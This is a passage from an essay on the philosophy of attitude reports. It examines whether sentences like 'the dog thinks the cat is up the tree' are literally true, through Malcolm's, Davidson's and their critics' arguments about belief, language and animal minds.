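# What "he thinks that p" implies about the mind of a person, an animal or a machine

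## How sentences of the form "he thinks that p" work

An attitude report is a sentence that ascribes a mental state using a that-clause, such as "she thinks that it is raining", "he hopes that the train is late" or "the dog thinks that the cat is up the tree". The that-clause gives what the subject thinks, hopes or wants. English speakers often drop the word "that", so "she thinks it's raining" is the same report. People often make such reports about each other and about animals, and they mostly agree on which ones are true, but they agree much less on what makes them true. For example, a man who says that his dog thinks the cat is up the tree might be describing something that went on inside the dog, or only a pattern in how the dog behaves.

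Most of the literature discusses "believe" rather than "think". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), philosophers use "believe" to mean roughly taking something to be the case, which requires neither reflection nor doubt. In this sense, ordinary adults believe that they have heads. In everyday speech, however, "I believe that" often signals either a faith-like conviction or that the speaker is unsure, as the entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes. "Thinks that" is closer to what philosophers mean, though it has its own ambiguity.

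### The relational analysis

A proposition is what someone says with a declarative sentence. It is true or false, and people can say the same one in different words or languages. For example, "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. People can also take different attitudes to the same proposition. A driver may fear that the road is icy, while her passenger doubts it and her child hopes it is.

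On the standard account, called the relational analysis, "S thinks that p" states a relation between a subject S and a proposition p, which the that-clause picks out. In logical notation the sentence has the form Thinks(S, p), just as "Jill kicked the ball" has the form Kicked(Jill, the ball). The analysis easily explains some everyday inferences. For example, if Jack believes everything Jill believes, and Jill believes that the road is icy, then Jack believes it too. This inference needs no further explanation if there are things that Jill believes and Jack believes all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* counts "Jack believes everything Jill believes" as a report of the same family, although no that-clause follows the verb. Other sentences fit the analysis less well (it is controversial whether "Jack fears Jill" contains a hidden proposition),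 and some philosophers, following Bertrand Russell, deny that the that-clause names any single thing.

A sentence works differently inside a that-clause than it does on its own. Lepore and Ludwig give the example "Galileo believed that the earth moves" in *Davidson*, a survey of the American philosopher Donald Davidson's work. Anyone who knows the words understands this sentence the first time they hear it, so its meaning must depend on the meanings of its parts. Yet the report could be true even if the earth stood still. Replacing "the earth" with "the third planet from the sun" could also make a true report false, although both expressions refer to the same planet. The same replacement could not make "the earth moves" false when that sentence stands alone.

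The relational analysis leaves open what it takes for a subject to stand in the relation. *Davidson on Believers* defines having a propositional attitude as standing in "some appropriate relation" to a proposition, and nearly all the dispute is about what counts as appropriate. Many relations don't involve doing anything at a particular moment. Jill can be taller than Jack while both of them are asleep. But the grammar of "he thinks that p" makes thinking that p look like doing something with p at a particular moment, as Jill does something to a ball when she kicks it.

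Philosophers also disagree about what propositions are. Some think a proposition has a structure like that of a sentence. Others, among them Robert Stalnaker, think it is the set of possible worlds (complete ways things might be) in which it is true. Stalnaker's view suits cases of partial understanding. A small child learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before she knows what doctors do, and Stalnaker would say that she half believes it, because she can rule out some but not all of the possibilities in which her father is not a doctor. A well-known problem for the view is that every mathematical truth is true in every possible world, so anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 would thereby believe that the cosine of 0 is 1, which seems absurd. The choice between the two views matters for animals, because a creature without sentences may well have no access to sentence-like objects, but it is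 less obvious that such a creature cannot tell some possibilities from others.

### Having a thought and holding a belief

To entertain a proposition is to have it in mind at a given time, whether or not one accepts it. A juror entertains the proposition that the defendant lied when the prosecutor suggests it, and she may then accept it, reject it or suspend judgment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as Cartesian the view that people first consider a proposition and then decide whether to believe it. It contrasts this with a Spinozan view, on which people automatically believe any proposition they encounter and need a second, effortful step to reject it. Even if the Spinozan view is right, the juror can still consider a proposition she has already rejected, so entertaining a proposition is different from believing it.

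People also believe things they are not thinking about at the time. Suppose a driver is talking about a film and, still talking, slows down for a shaded bend in winter. Her passenger can correctly say "she thinks the road is icy", even if she has been thinking only about the film. Philosophers distinguish an occurrent thought, which happens at a particular time, from a standing belief, which a person keeps whether or not she is attending to the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the distinction with a rough parallel in English verb forms: "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina sleeps, but "Corina is running a six-minute mile" cannot. Similarly, "she thinks the road is icy" usually ascribes a standing belief, while "she is thinking that the road is icy" ascribes an occurrent thought. If the passenger remarks on the speed and the driver answers "ice",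 she then has the occurrent thought as well.

The driver did not attend to the proposition, but the example does not show that nothing inside her carried the information. Her foot came off the pedal for a reason, and some philosophers count a belief as occurrent whenever it is guiding behavior, conscious or not. On one common view, a standing belief is a representation stored in memory, and it becomes occurrent when the person retrieves it. Someone who identifies belief with a set of dispositions will say that the passing thought is a manifestation of the belief, and that strictly speaking there may be no occurrent beliefs. On any of these accounts, the passenger did not say that his friend was attending to the proposition.

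We rightly ascribe tacit beliefs to people who have never considered the matter. Someone who knows that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and nobody has thought through the whole series. This is a problem for the suggestion that a standing belief is what an earlier conscious thought leaves behind. The usual explanation of tacit beliefs is that the person could quickly derive each of them from something she has in memory. But quickness comes in degrees, so there is no sharp line between what she tacitly believes and what she would only come to believe if someone asked her. A determined defender of the link between believing and consciously thinking could therefore insist that she doesn't yet believe any of the claims in the planet series and would only come to believe them if asked. He would then have to call false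 a great deal of what people ordinarily say about one another.

Sincere judgment is also not enough for belief. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses a person who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. He argues that this person's occurrent judgment diverges from their dispositional belief, which is best described as "in-between".

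### Whose words the that-clause contains

Whoever reports a thought chooses the words in the that-clause, and the subject might not use the same words. Suppose the driver notices that a gray car is following too closely, but doesn't know that it is an unmarked police car. Does she think that the police car is too close?

On the opaque reading of a report, swapping two names or descriptions of the same thing can change whether the report is true. "She thinks that the police car is too close" is then false, since she would deny that there is a police car behind her. On the transparent reading, the swap cannot change whether the report is true, and the sentence is true because the car she thinks is too close is a police car. Her passenger, who has recognized the car, might well say afterwards "she thought the police were driving too close", and nobody who knew the facts would say he had misreported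 her view. Philosophers often call these readings *de dicto* and *de re* respectively, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* warns that different people have used the labels to mean different things.

In the stock example of opacity, Lois Lane does not know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. "Lois believes that Superman is strong" seems true and "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" seems false, although both names belong to one man. This verdict relies on two principles that Saul Kripke discussed under the name of disquotation. Someone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses, and someone who in the same way denies it or withholds acceptance does not believe what it expresses. Lois accepts "Superman is strong" and denies "Clark Kent is strong". Gottlob Frege, who first posed the puzzle in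 1892, explained such cases by proposing that a name inside a that-clause refers to a way of representing its usual bearer, rather than to the bearer. On this proposal, the two names in the sentences about Lois's beliefs refer to her two ways of representing the same man.

Frege's proposal works less well for other reports. When Bob Smith says "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics", his word "I" doesn't show how Alice thinks of him. And "many people believe that Bob Smith will solve it" can be true even if they all think of him differently. Partly for such reasons, many philosophers since the 1980s have doubted that attitude reports are ambiguous, and have used the conversational setting to explain why the same wording can seem right on one occasion and wrong on another.

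When we report a person's thought, our main evidence about wording is which sentences the person accepts. A dog does not accept or reject sentences, so an opaque report about a dog needs some other support. A transparent report requires only that we identify the things the dog's thought is about, but it does not settle whether the dog entertained anything. The choice between the two readings concerns how we may describe the objects of a thought, and the driver's worry about the gray car could be occurrent or standing on either reading.

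### Three claims about the dog

A cat runs up an oak. The dog that was chasing it stands at the trunk and barks, and the dog's owner says, "He thinks the cat is up the tree." Each of the following claims has some appeal.

(a) Some reports of the form "the dog thinks that p" are literally true.

(b) Such a report is true only if the subject entertained p.

(c) Nothing without a language can entertain a proposition.

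Claims (a), (b) and (c) cannot all be true. By (a), some report about a dog is true, so by (b) that dog entertained a proposition. But dogs have no language, so by (c) no dog ever entertained one. Any two of the claims are consistent.

Everyday practice supports (a). *Belief and representation in nonhuman animals* opens with examples such as "The cat thinks it is time to be fed", and people rely on such sentences to make sense of what animals do. (a) includes the word "literally" because someone can accept that this way of talking is useful and still deny that it is true.

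René Descartes argued for an early version of claim (c). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* takes him to have meant occurrent thought when he denied thought to animals, and he called speech "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body". His argument was an inference to the best explanation. Magpies and parrots have the organs for speech but never use them to declare anything, so missing organs do not explain why animals don't speak. Nor does a lack of intelligence, since people born deaf invent signs and even people of very little intelligence learn to talk. Descartes concluded that animals have no thoughts to express. Such an argument is weaker if it overlooks another plausible explanation. Some researchers, following Noam Chomsky, propose that animals don't speak because they lack recursion, the capacity to build endlessly many expressions from a finite stock.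 This would explain their silence whether or not they have occurrent thoughts. Others point to insight learning as evidence of occurrent thought in creatures that never speak.

Claim (b) already looks weak, since the examples of the driver and the planets count against it for humans. A more cautious version requires only that the subject be *able* to entertain p. Corina does not count as someone who runs a six-minute mile unless there are conditions in which she would actually run one. Similarly, one might hold that nobody has a standing belief unless there are conditions in which the thought would occur to them. The driver and anyone who knows how many planets there are meet this condition, but the dog does not if (c) is true.

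Norman Malcolm held that Fido can think that the cat is in the tree but cannot entertain that thought, so he rejects (b) in both versions. So do philosophers who take belief to be a disposition that can show itself in action without any inner episode. Lingualists, who hold that only creatures with a language can have beliefs, reject (a). Philosophers who credit animals with inner representations, such as Jerry Fodor, who hypothesized an internal language of thought, reject (c), because on their view a creature can have a proposition in mind without speaking any public language.

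Davidson is a lingualist, but he does not rely on (b), since he does not equate believing something with entertaining it. He argues that to have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief, which includes grasping that beliefs can be false, and that it cannot have this concept without a language. The driver meets this condition even while she chats about the film, because she understands that she could be wrong about the ice. On Davidson's argument, the dog does not meet it and so would have no beliefs even if (b) were false.

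## Malcolm: a dog can think that p without having the thought that p

Norman Malcolm (1911–1990) was an American philosopher who taught at Cornell University for three decades. He met Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in 1938–39 and returned to study with him after the war. Like Wittgenstein, he thought that philosophers go wrong when they forget how people ordinarily use words such as "knowledge" and "consciousness" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)*). He examined the word "thinks" in "Thoughtless Brutes", his 1972 presidential address to the Eastern Division of the American Philosophical Association, reprinted in his book *Thought and Knowledge* (1977).

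### The argument against Descartes

In the *Principles of Philosophy*, Descartes applied the word "thought" to everything that happens in us and of which we are conscious, including willing, imagining and feeling. Piekarski (2015), in *Czy pytanie o myślenie zwierząt jest pytaniem z zakresu etyki?*, follows Malcolm's address closely and reports that Malcolm found two elements in this notion. One is a propositional content, such as "the lion may attack me". The other is the thinker's attitude to that content, as in "I am afraid that the lion may attack me". If every human sensation includes a thought, and every thought combines a content with an attitude, then every human sensation, even a toothache, involves a proposition.

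This helps explain how Descartes could move from the claim that animals lack thoughts to the claim that they lack real sensations. On this reading, an animal has no propositional contents, so kicking it only stimulates its organs. Malcolm concludes that Descartes distinguished the mental from the bodily by whether it has propositional content, and so used one concept of sensation for people and another for animals. But Cottingham, in *A Brute to the Brutes?*, disputes the standard view that Descartes denied animals all feeling. *Descartes on the intellectual nature of human sense perception* (2015) supports part of Malcolm's reading by arguing, against most interpreters, that Descartes did conceive of thought as propositional.

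Malcolm replied that Descartes had "exaggerated" the part that propositions play in people's mental lives, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. If people often feel, perceive and believe things without having a proposition in mind, then a dog's inability to have one in mind is no reason to deny that it feels, perceives and believes things.

### Thinking and having a thought

Malcolm's best-known example is a story that Davidson later quoted to argue that dogs have no beliefs. A dog is chasing the neighbor's cat. The cat runs toward an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, so it runs to the oak, rears up on its hind legs, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. People watching from a window say, "He thinks that the cat went up that oak."

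They say "thinks" because the dog is wrong. If it had barked at the maple, they might just have said that it had found the cat. In other cases the word adds less. According to Piekarski, Malcolm took "he thinks he's about to be fed" to mean little more than that the dog wants to eat.

Malcolm then contrasts "thinks that" with "has the thought that". According to Österman's *MacIntyre and Malcolm on the Continuity Between the Animal and the Human*, people would naturally say that the barking dog thinks the cat is up the tree, but they would not say that it *has the thought that* the cat is up the tree, because this implies that the dog framed a proposition. Framing a proposition, in this sense, is much the same as entertaining it.

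The same contrast applies to people. Suppose a man feels in his pocket for his car keys. A friend who sees him can truly say "he thinks his keys are in his pocket". The friend's report contains a complete sentence about keys, but it doesn't follow that the man said any such sentence to himself. Malcolm's general point is that "grammatical form is no index of psychological reality" (p. 51 of the 1977 reprint).

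Malcolm thought philosophers assume that thinking that p requires having the thought that p because they take having thoughts as the model for all thinking. He drew on Wittgenstein's *Blue and Brown Books* to explain why. The verb "think" looks like "eat", "run" and "write", and we eat with our mouths, run with our legs and write with our hands. We are therefore tempted to look for something we think with, and to picture the mind as a place that contains thoughts. In *Introduction*, Preston traces one version of this picture to Plato, whose Socrates describes thinking as a conversation the soul has with itself. He finds a related version in Bertrand Russell, who held that to have a thought is to have an attitude toward a proposition. Malcolm replied that there is no standard case of thinking, just as there is no standard piece of furniture that would make a bed an imperfect table.

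According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Malcolm held that a creature without language cannot have thoughts. He also thought it a mistake to identify thoughts with their linguistic expression, since people have many thoughts that they never express. But we can attribute an unspoken thought to a woman only because she speaks a language in which people report such thoughts afterwards ("it crossed my mind yesterday that you were lying"). A dog makes no such reports, but it can still think that the cat is up the oak, and be wrong about it.

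The encyclopedia attributes two further views to Malcolm that are harder to fit with the rest. The first is that some higher animals have a few thoughts "by analogy", because they respond to human speech. For example, Rover, told to get the rabbit, chases the rabbit and ignores the squirrel. This view conflicts with the claim about creatures without language, unless obeying a few commands counts as having a little language. The second is that "the dog believes the squirrel is up the tree" is correct, but "the dog believes *that* the squirrel is up the tree" is not. But the "that" is optional in English, and Österman suspects that Malcolm did not much care whether we say the dog "thinks", "believes" or "has a belief".

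### How much the human cases show

The man with the keys is another counterexample to claim (b), that "he thinks that p" is true only if he entertained p. The example removes one reason for calling such reports about dogs false, but it does not show that any of them are true. There are two ways to resist that further conclusion.

Someone might instead defend the more cautious version of (b), which requires only that the subject be *able* to entertain p. The dog still fails this requirement. Examples about adults cannot refute it, because adults can nearly always put their beliefs into words. Examples about infants are more useful, and Malcolm later gave one, but anyone who doubts the dog example will probably doubt the infant one too.

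Someone might also question how much follows from the way people talk. W. V. Quine described the ascription of beliefs to animals as a "dramatic idiom", in which we imagine ourselves in the animal's place and say what we would then be inclined to say. On this view, the people at the window are speaking naturally but not stating a fact. Bennett (1988) disagrees in *Thoughtful Brutes*, arguing that we can infer an animal's beliefs from its behavior in reasonably disciplined ways, and that when we ascribe a belief to an animal we make "a sober though perhaps not basic statement of fact". Malcolm's story gives Bennett some support. If the people at the window learned that the dog barks at that oak every afternoon, whether or not there is a cat, they would take back what they said. They treat it as a claim that evidence can overturn, which people don't usually do with make-believe.

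### Wittgenstein on what a dog can expect

If a dog's behavior is what entitles us to say what it thinks, there should be some beliefs and expectations that no dog's behavior could entitle us to ascribe. *Donald Davidson*, a short introduction to Davidson's "Rational Animals", cites one of Wittgenstein's examples, that we can say a dog expects his master to beat him, but not that he expects his master to beat him *tomorrow*. If a dog cowers when its master picks up a stick, that counts as expecting a blow. A person can say "tomorrow", but it is hard to think of anything a dog could do today that would count as expecting a blow tomorrow rather than the day after.

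In *Wittgenstein and Animal Minds*, Lynch mentions two similar remarks by Wittgenstein, that it makes no sense to suppose that a dog hopes or that it pretends to be in pain. Lynch discusses them because some people associate Wittgenstein with the view that animals have no minds. The remark about the beating is poor evidence for that interpretation, since Wittgenstein allows there that the dog expects something.

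Wittgenstein also influenced Malcolm's account of what people are doing when they ascribe mental states. In *Zettel*, Wittgenstein calls our ways of talking about other people's pain a continuation of primitive behavior. When someone screams and clutches his leg, we are immediately certain that he is in pain and we react, without first noting his movements and inferring the pain from them. Malcolm thought that we respond to animals in the same way. On this account, the owner who says "he thinks the cat's up there" is not offering a hypothesis about what is going on inside his dog.

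### The cat at the mouse hole

Malcolm made a stronger claim in a later essay, collected in *Wittgensteinian Themes* (1995) and quoted by Österman. It would be natural to say that a cat watching a mouse hole believes a mouse may come out. According to Malcolm, when we say this we are placing the cat's behavior in the larger pattern of how cats hunt mice, not attributing to it the propositional thought "A mouse may appear". Similarly, we could say that an infant reaching for its milk bottle believes there is milk in it. Malcolm thinks this means only that the infant reaches for the bottle from which it has fed in the past, and perhaps also that it will push the bottle away if it tastes chalk water. The belief here is "nothing other than this behaviour in these circumstances; not a source of the behavior". Malcolm adds that words and sentences will gradually develop out of the infant's behavior,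 but not out of the cat's.

According to this passage, the cat frames no proposition, and no inner state that we might call the cat's belief explains why it watches the hole. "Thoughtless Brutes" argues for the first claim. Does that claim give us any reason to accept the second?

Framing a proposition could mean going over it consciously. In that sense, the man who felt for his keys framed nothing, but an unconscious state may still have moved his hand. Jerry Fodor's hypothesis, as Preston describes it, is that thinking consists of operations on sentences of an innate inner language, below the level of awareness. If Fodor is right, a sentence in the man's head meaning that his keys are in his pocket helped to move his hand, although he said nothing to himself. Framing a proposition could also mean using any inner representation with that content, conscious or not. In that sense, to say that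 the cat frames no proposition is to deny that it has inner states of Fodor's kind. The example of the keys doesn't support that denial, because what the man did or didn't say to himself is no evidence about what happens below awareness.

Some accounts of the inner state are less demanding than Fodor's. In 1927, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested that when we say a chicken believes a certain kind of caterpillar to be poisonous, we may mean merely that it avoids eating such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. Crane (2010), in *What is distinctive about human thought?*, thinks that the chicken does have a belief, a simple state that represents the world correctly or incorrectly and guides what the chicken does. The chicken can have this belief without having the concept of poison or any beliefs about its own beliefs. Crane can therefore agree with Malcolm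 that the animal frames no proposition and still hold that its belief explains its behavior.

So Malcolm needed a separate argument against inner states, and he gave one in *Consciousness and Causality* (1984), which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. He argued that a brain state has a definite duration, such as 8.1 seconds, but it normally makes no sense to time a belief or an intention that way, so beliefs and intentions cannot be brain states. The encyclopedia objects that brain research might one day discover exact correlations between brain states and beliefs or intentions, and that scientists often revise ordinary concepts as they learn more. Even if Malcolm's argument succeeds, it shows only that a belief is not *identical* to a brain state. Some state of the dog's brain might still explain why the dog barks at the oak.

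There is good reason to think that some inner state does explain this. Suppose two dogs reach the oak together, both wanting the cat, but only one of them saw it swerve. That dog runs on to the maple, while the other stays at the oak and barks. The dogs differ in what they saw a few seconds ago, and it is hard to see how this could affect what they do now unless it left some difference inside them.

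Malcolm was willing to resist even this. In his lectures on memory he argued that our concept of remembering a fact does not commit us to a brain state that lasts from the time of learning until now, and he thought we want such a mechanism because we abhor the idea of "action at a distance-in-time". He was probably right about the concept, since people talked about memory long before they knew what brains were for. But remembering may still depend on such a state, just as bacteria soured milk before anyone knew about them. Still, the two dogs do not show that Fodor is right, because the difference between them could be something cruder than a representation of a cat in an oak, such as a tendency to keep running toward the place where the cat was last in view.

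### MacIntyre's objection

Alasdair MacIntyre objects to Malcolm in *Dependent Rational Animals*, which aims to show that human rationality develops out of capacities we share with dolphins, apes and dogs. He thinks these animals can distinguish true from false without language: a dog notices that the cat isn't up that tree after all, and changes what it is doing. In a passage that Österman quotes, he points out that Malcolm's dog "acts on its belief". It therefore seems reasonable to ask whether the belief, besides causing the dog's behavior, gives the dog a reason for it. He adds that we can ask this only if we are entitled to ascribe beliefs to the dog, which he thinks requires crediting it with concepts. Davidson accepts this requirement but denies that animals have concepts, while MacIntyre thinks some do.

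MacIntyre's question is awkward for Malcolm, who relies heavily on ordinary language. The people at the window could just as naturally have said "he's barking at the oak *because* he thinks the cat went up it". If the belief is just barking at the oak in these circumstances, their explanation is circular.

Österman replies that MacIntyre has misunderstood Malcolm. When we say that the dog believes the cat is up the tree, we are describing what we see the dog do, not what caused its behavior. The phrase "*has* a belief" misleads us because it suggests something separate from the action that comes before it. Österman argues that once MacIntyre accepts this picture, he has to treat minds as something we infer from behavior, an idea he himself rejects as a Cartesian mistake. She also accuses him of arguing in a circle, since he infers an animal's reasoning from its actions and then finds the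 reasoning in those same actions. She prefers Marie McGinn's description of a cat stalking a bird, in which the cat's intention to catch the bird is the meaning of its fixed stare and careful steps, rather than something hidden behind them.

Österman does not discuss the word "because", but a defender of Malcolm could answer that it doesn't always introduce an earlier cause. If a man is chopping onions because he's making soup, the soup-making is the larger activity that the chopping belongs to, not a separate event that sets it off. In the same way, "because he thinks the cat went up it" might place the barking within the larger activity of chasing a cat. I think this works quite well for the stalking cat, whose behavior is all part of one activity and fully visible.

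Treating a belief as behavior works less well for the dog at the oak, because whether the dog barks depends on what it wants as well as on what it thinks. A dog that thought the same thing about the cat but had no interest in cats might stay on the porch. The two dogs would then share a belief but behave differently, so the belief cannot simply be the behavior.

### Whether this is behaviorism

Behaviorists, in the sense used here, hold that talk about someone's mind is really talk about his bodily behavior, which we could in principle describe without mental words. Malcolm sounds like a behaviorist when he says that the infant's belief is nothing other than its behavior.

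Österman denies that Malcolm is a behaviorist. A behaviorist reduces the mental to the bodily, whereas on her reading of Malcolm we cannot separate the two when we describe what an animal does. Words like "nervously" and "happily" describe behavior directly, rather than adding an interpretation to a more basic description in terms of muscles and joints. Malcolm's own examples support her, since he describes the cat as watching and as seeking a mouse, and neither is a mere movement of the body.

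The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a different defense. Malcolm held that behavior justifies us in saying that someone else is in pain, and that this link is part of the concept of pain. But people do not find out that they themselves are in pain by noticing that they are screaming. A child in pain cries without being taught to, and later learns to say "I'm in pain" instead. On this account, behavior *expresses* a mental state but is not identical to it, so Malcolm is not a behaviorist.

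This defends Malcolm's view of people well, but it helps less with the cat. The cat never says what it believes, so the difference between how we speak of ourselves and how we speak of others does not apply to it. The phrase "nothing other than this behaviour" is also hard to reconcile with the claim that behavior only expresses the mental state. Österman's defense works better here, though it answers only part of the charge. Malcolm does not reduce the cat's belief to bodily movements, but he agrees with the behaviorists that the belief is not an inner cause of what the cat does.

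He also faces one of their problems. Suppose the cat leaves the mouse hole to eat, sleeps for an hour and then goes straight back. Most people would say that it thought all along that there was a mouse in there, although for an hour it did nothing we would call watching or hunting. Malcolm could answer that the hour belongs to the larger pattern. But then the belief includes what the cat *would* do when it woke up, and his position comes close to Gilbert Ryle's view that beliefs are dispositions.

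## Davidson and Frey: belief requires language

Malcolm agreed with Descartes that a creature without language has no thoughts, but he allowed that a dog can think that a cat went up an oak. Donald Davidson denied that a dog can think even that. He claimed in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that a creature cannot have thoughts unless it interprets the speech of another, and he defended the claim again in "Rational Animals" (1982).

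Davidson used "thought" to mean any propositional attitude, such as a belief, a desire or an intention. He did not hold that thinking is silent speech, or that every thought needs a sentence to express it, so the man who feels for his keys without saying anything to himself is not a counterexample. He also granted that a creature without language can tell colors and shapes apart, learn skills and respond to new stimuli as it did to old ones. But he held that such a creature cannot believe or want anything to be the case. He added that this is no reason to treat animals less kindly than people.

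### The oldest tree in sight

Suppose the oak at which Malcolm's dog barks is also the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Does it think that the cat went up the same tree as last time? Davidson finds it hard to make sense of such questions. He asks a similar one in "Thought and Talk" about a dog whose master is president of the bank. If the dog knows that its master is home, does it also know that the president of the bank is home?

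We can set out the argument from opacity as follows.

1. Believing that the cat went up the oak is different from believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight.
2. A creature has one of these beliefs rather than the other only if something it does, or would do, could show which one it has.
3. Nothing that a creature without language does, or would do, could show this.
4. So no creature without language believes that the cat went up the oak.

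Premise 1 relies on the opaque reading of belief reports, which Davidson takes to be the mark of a propositional attitude. Premise 2 comes from his view that an interpreter could discover someone's beliefs, given enough information about what that person does and would do. Premise 3 is plausible because we usually settle such questions about people by asking them. Even with people, actions alone are often not enough to settle them. Davidson's example is a man who pulls on both ends of a piece of string. He might be testing his arms or playing a game, but if he says that he wants to break the string, we know what he is doing.

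However, some of the dog's behavior bears on these questions. If it runs to last week's tree whichever way the cat goes, that suggests it expects the cat to be in the same tree as last time. And we have good reason to deny that it thinks of the oak as the oldest tree in sight, since nothing suggests that dogs keep track of the ages of trees. Finer distinctions are harder to establish, and it isn't clear what would show that the dog thinks of the oak as a tree rather than as a tall thing that cats climb.

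Adina Roskies raises two objections in *Davidson on Believers*. First, even if propositional attitudes and language are both opaque and have definite contents, it doesn't follow that attitudes require language, because something else, such as Fodor's inner language of thought, might have the same features. Second, she doubts that all human beliefs have definite contents. A child, for example, may say "Daddy is a doctor" before she knows what doctors do.

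Roskies also thinks that Davidson confuses what it takes to have a belief with what would show that someone has one. A rash is evidence of Lyme disease, although some people with the disease have no rash and most rashes have other causes. Similarly, a dog's sensible and predictable behavior could be good but inconclusive evidence that it has beliefs. Davidson could reply that having a belief, unlike having a disease, is nothing more than being correctly interpretable as having it. But then he needs a reason why dogs can't be correctly interpreted as having beliefs, since their behavior often makes sense in terms of beliefs and desires.

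### A web of beliefs about trees

A transparent reading of the report might avoid the questions about the oldest tree. On this reading, the oak is a tree that the dog thinks the cat went up, and how the dog thinks of the oak is left open. Davidson replies that the dog must still pick out the oak in some way, and he asks how. He doubts that the dog can think of it as a tree, because this would require many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No particular belief on the list is essential, but if the dog has hardly any of them, there is no reason to say that its belief is about a tree, still less about an oak. Similarly, the dog would need many general beliefs about cats to think of the cat as a cat.

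This gives us the argument from holism, the view that what someone believes depends on what else they believe.

1. A belief is about a tree only if the believer has many other beliefs about trees, most of them true and most of them consistent with one another.
2. Only a creature with language has so many connected beliefs.
3. So no creature without language has a belief about a tree.

Premise 1 fits how we interpret people. If a man says there is an oak in his garden, but denies that it is a plant, has a trunk or could fall over, we suspect that he means something else by "oak". The argument also applies to other attitudes, since a man who hopes or fears that the cat went up the oak needs much the same background beliefs.

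Premise 2 is harder to defend. A dog treats trees as things that it must run around and that cats can climb. This list is short compared with ours, but Davidson gives no minimum length, and a small child who has just learned the word "tree" may not have a much longer one.

Hans-Johann Glock (2000), in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, concludes that animals can have simple thoughts. He calls this an intermediate position between lingualism and mentalism, the view that animals' thoughts differ from ours only in degree. He accepts that the arguments from opacity and holism show something about how far thought requires language, but not that animals have no thoughts. He also concedes that saying a dog thinks the cat is up the tree is somewhat incongruous, because our words have conceptual connections that go beyond anything in the dog's behavior. For example, our word "tree" is connected with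 timber, seeds and shade. On Glock's view, the report can be true of the dog even though these connections have no counterpart in its life.

Geert Keil, in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, is more sympathetic to Davidson. He points out that our vocabulary for beliefs and intentions fits adult human beings best, so infants and animals will be awkward cases whoever is right. These abilities also develop gradually, but that supports neither side. Nobody can say on which day a child formed its first intention, just as nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not. Keil also thinks that animals cannot have a large and important class of beliefs and desires, because they cannot acquire the concepts involved.

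Keil is probably right about that, and few people would say that a dog can wonder whether there is a largest prime number. But this doesn't show that the dog has no beliefs about the cat. Davidson himself says that opacity and holism suggest only that there cannot be much thought without language. He needs another argument to rule out even simple thoughts.

### Surprise and the concept of belief

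Roskies calls this further argument Davidson's "Master Argument". In her reconstruction it has three premises.

1. If a creature has propositional attitudes, it has beliefs.
2. If it has beliefs, it has the concept of belief.
3. If it has the concept of belief, it has language.
4. So if a creature has propositional attitudes, it has language.

Davidson defends premise 2 with an example. He imagines believing that there is a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and being surprised to find no coin. He says that surprise requires him to be aware of the contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, not just to have changed his belief. This awareness is a belief about a belief, and without it he could be startled but not surprised. He then claims that a creature cannot have a general stock of beliefs unless it can be surprised in this way. So every believer needs the concept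 of belief, which Davidson explains as the concept of a state that can be true or false, depending on how things are.

*Donald Davidson* gives another illustration. The hammer orchid has a lip that resembles a female wasp, and male wasps try to mate with it. On this account the wasp has no belief, even though we might say it is mistaken, because it cannot distinguish getting what it was after from merely seeming to. A man who took a plant for a woman would, on the same account, have a false belief, because he could discover his mistake and be embarrassed by it.

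Premise 3 is that this concept requires language. In "Thought and Talk" Davidson argues that we get the idea of a belief, as something that may be false, from interpreting speech. Suppose a man points at an empty tree and says "There's a cat up there". We can conclude that he uses the word "cat" strangely, or that he uses it as we do and is mistaken. On this account, we use the idea of belief to explain why the sentences that people hold true differ from the ones that are true.

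In "Rational Animals" he adds a comparison with surveying. A man fixed to one spot could tell an object's direction but not its distance. If he could move, he could sight the object from two places and work out the distance. Davidson suggests that, similarly, two creatures that respond to the same object and communicate about it can each get the idea of an object that is there whatever either of them thinks. He calls this triangulation. He can think of no other way to get this idea, but he admits that he doesn't know how to show that communication is the only way.

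This admission matters for an example that Davidson takes from Donald Weiss. Arthur is a superdog from another planet who lives alone on Earth and has no language. He finds a piece of metal, heats it and hammers it, but it will not bend. He tries again more slowly and fails. He paces about, sits still for a quarter of an hour, then leaps up and builds a much bigger fire, and the metal bends. Davidson complains that Weiss's description begs the question, but he agrees that if Arthur is surprised, then Arthur has beliefs and can reflect on them. If we think that Arthur was surprised, we have an example of a creature that has the concept of belief but no language, and Davidson has no proof that such a case is impossible.

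Two critics question Davidson's argument from triangulation. Roskies asks why two creatures would need to speak to triangulate, rather than just act together on the same object. She also argues that I must already regard the other creature as part of the world outside my mind before its responses can teach me that there is such a world. Montminy, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, argues that Davidson's reasons show at best that a thinker must be *able* to triangulate, not that it must ever have done so. A creature that had always lived alone could therefore still have thoughts.

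### What counts as having the concept of belief

Roskies makes a more general objection to the Master Argument. She distinguishes three things Davidson might mean by "the concept of belief" and argues that, on each reading, one of his premises is false or unsupported.

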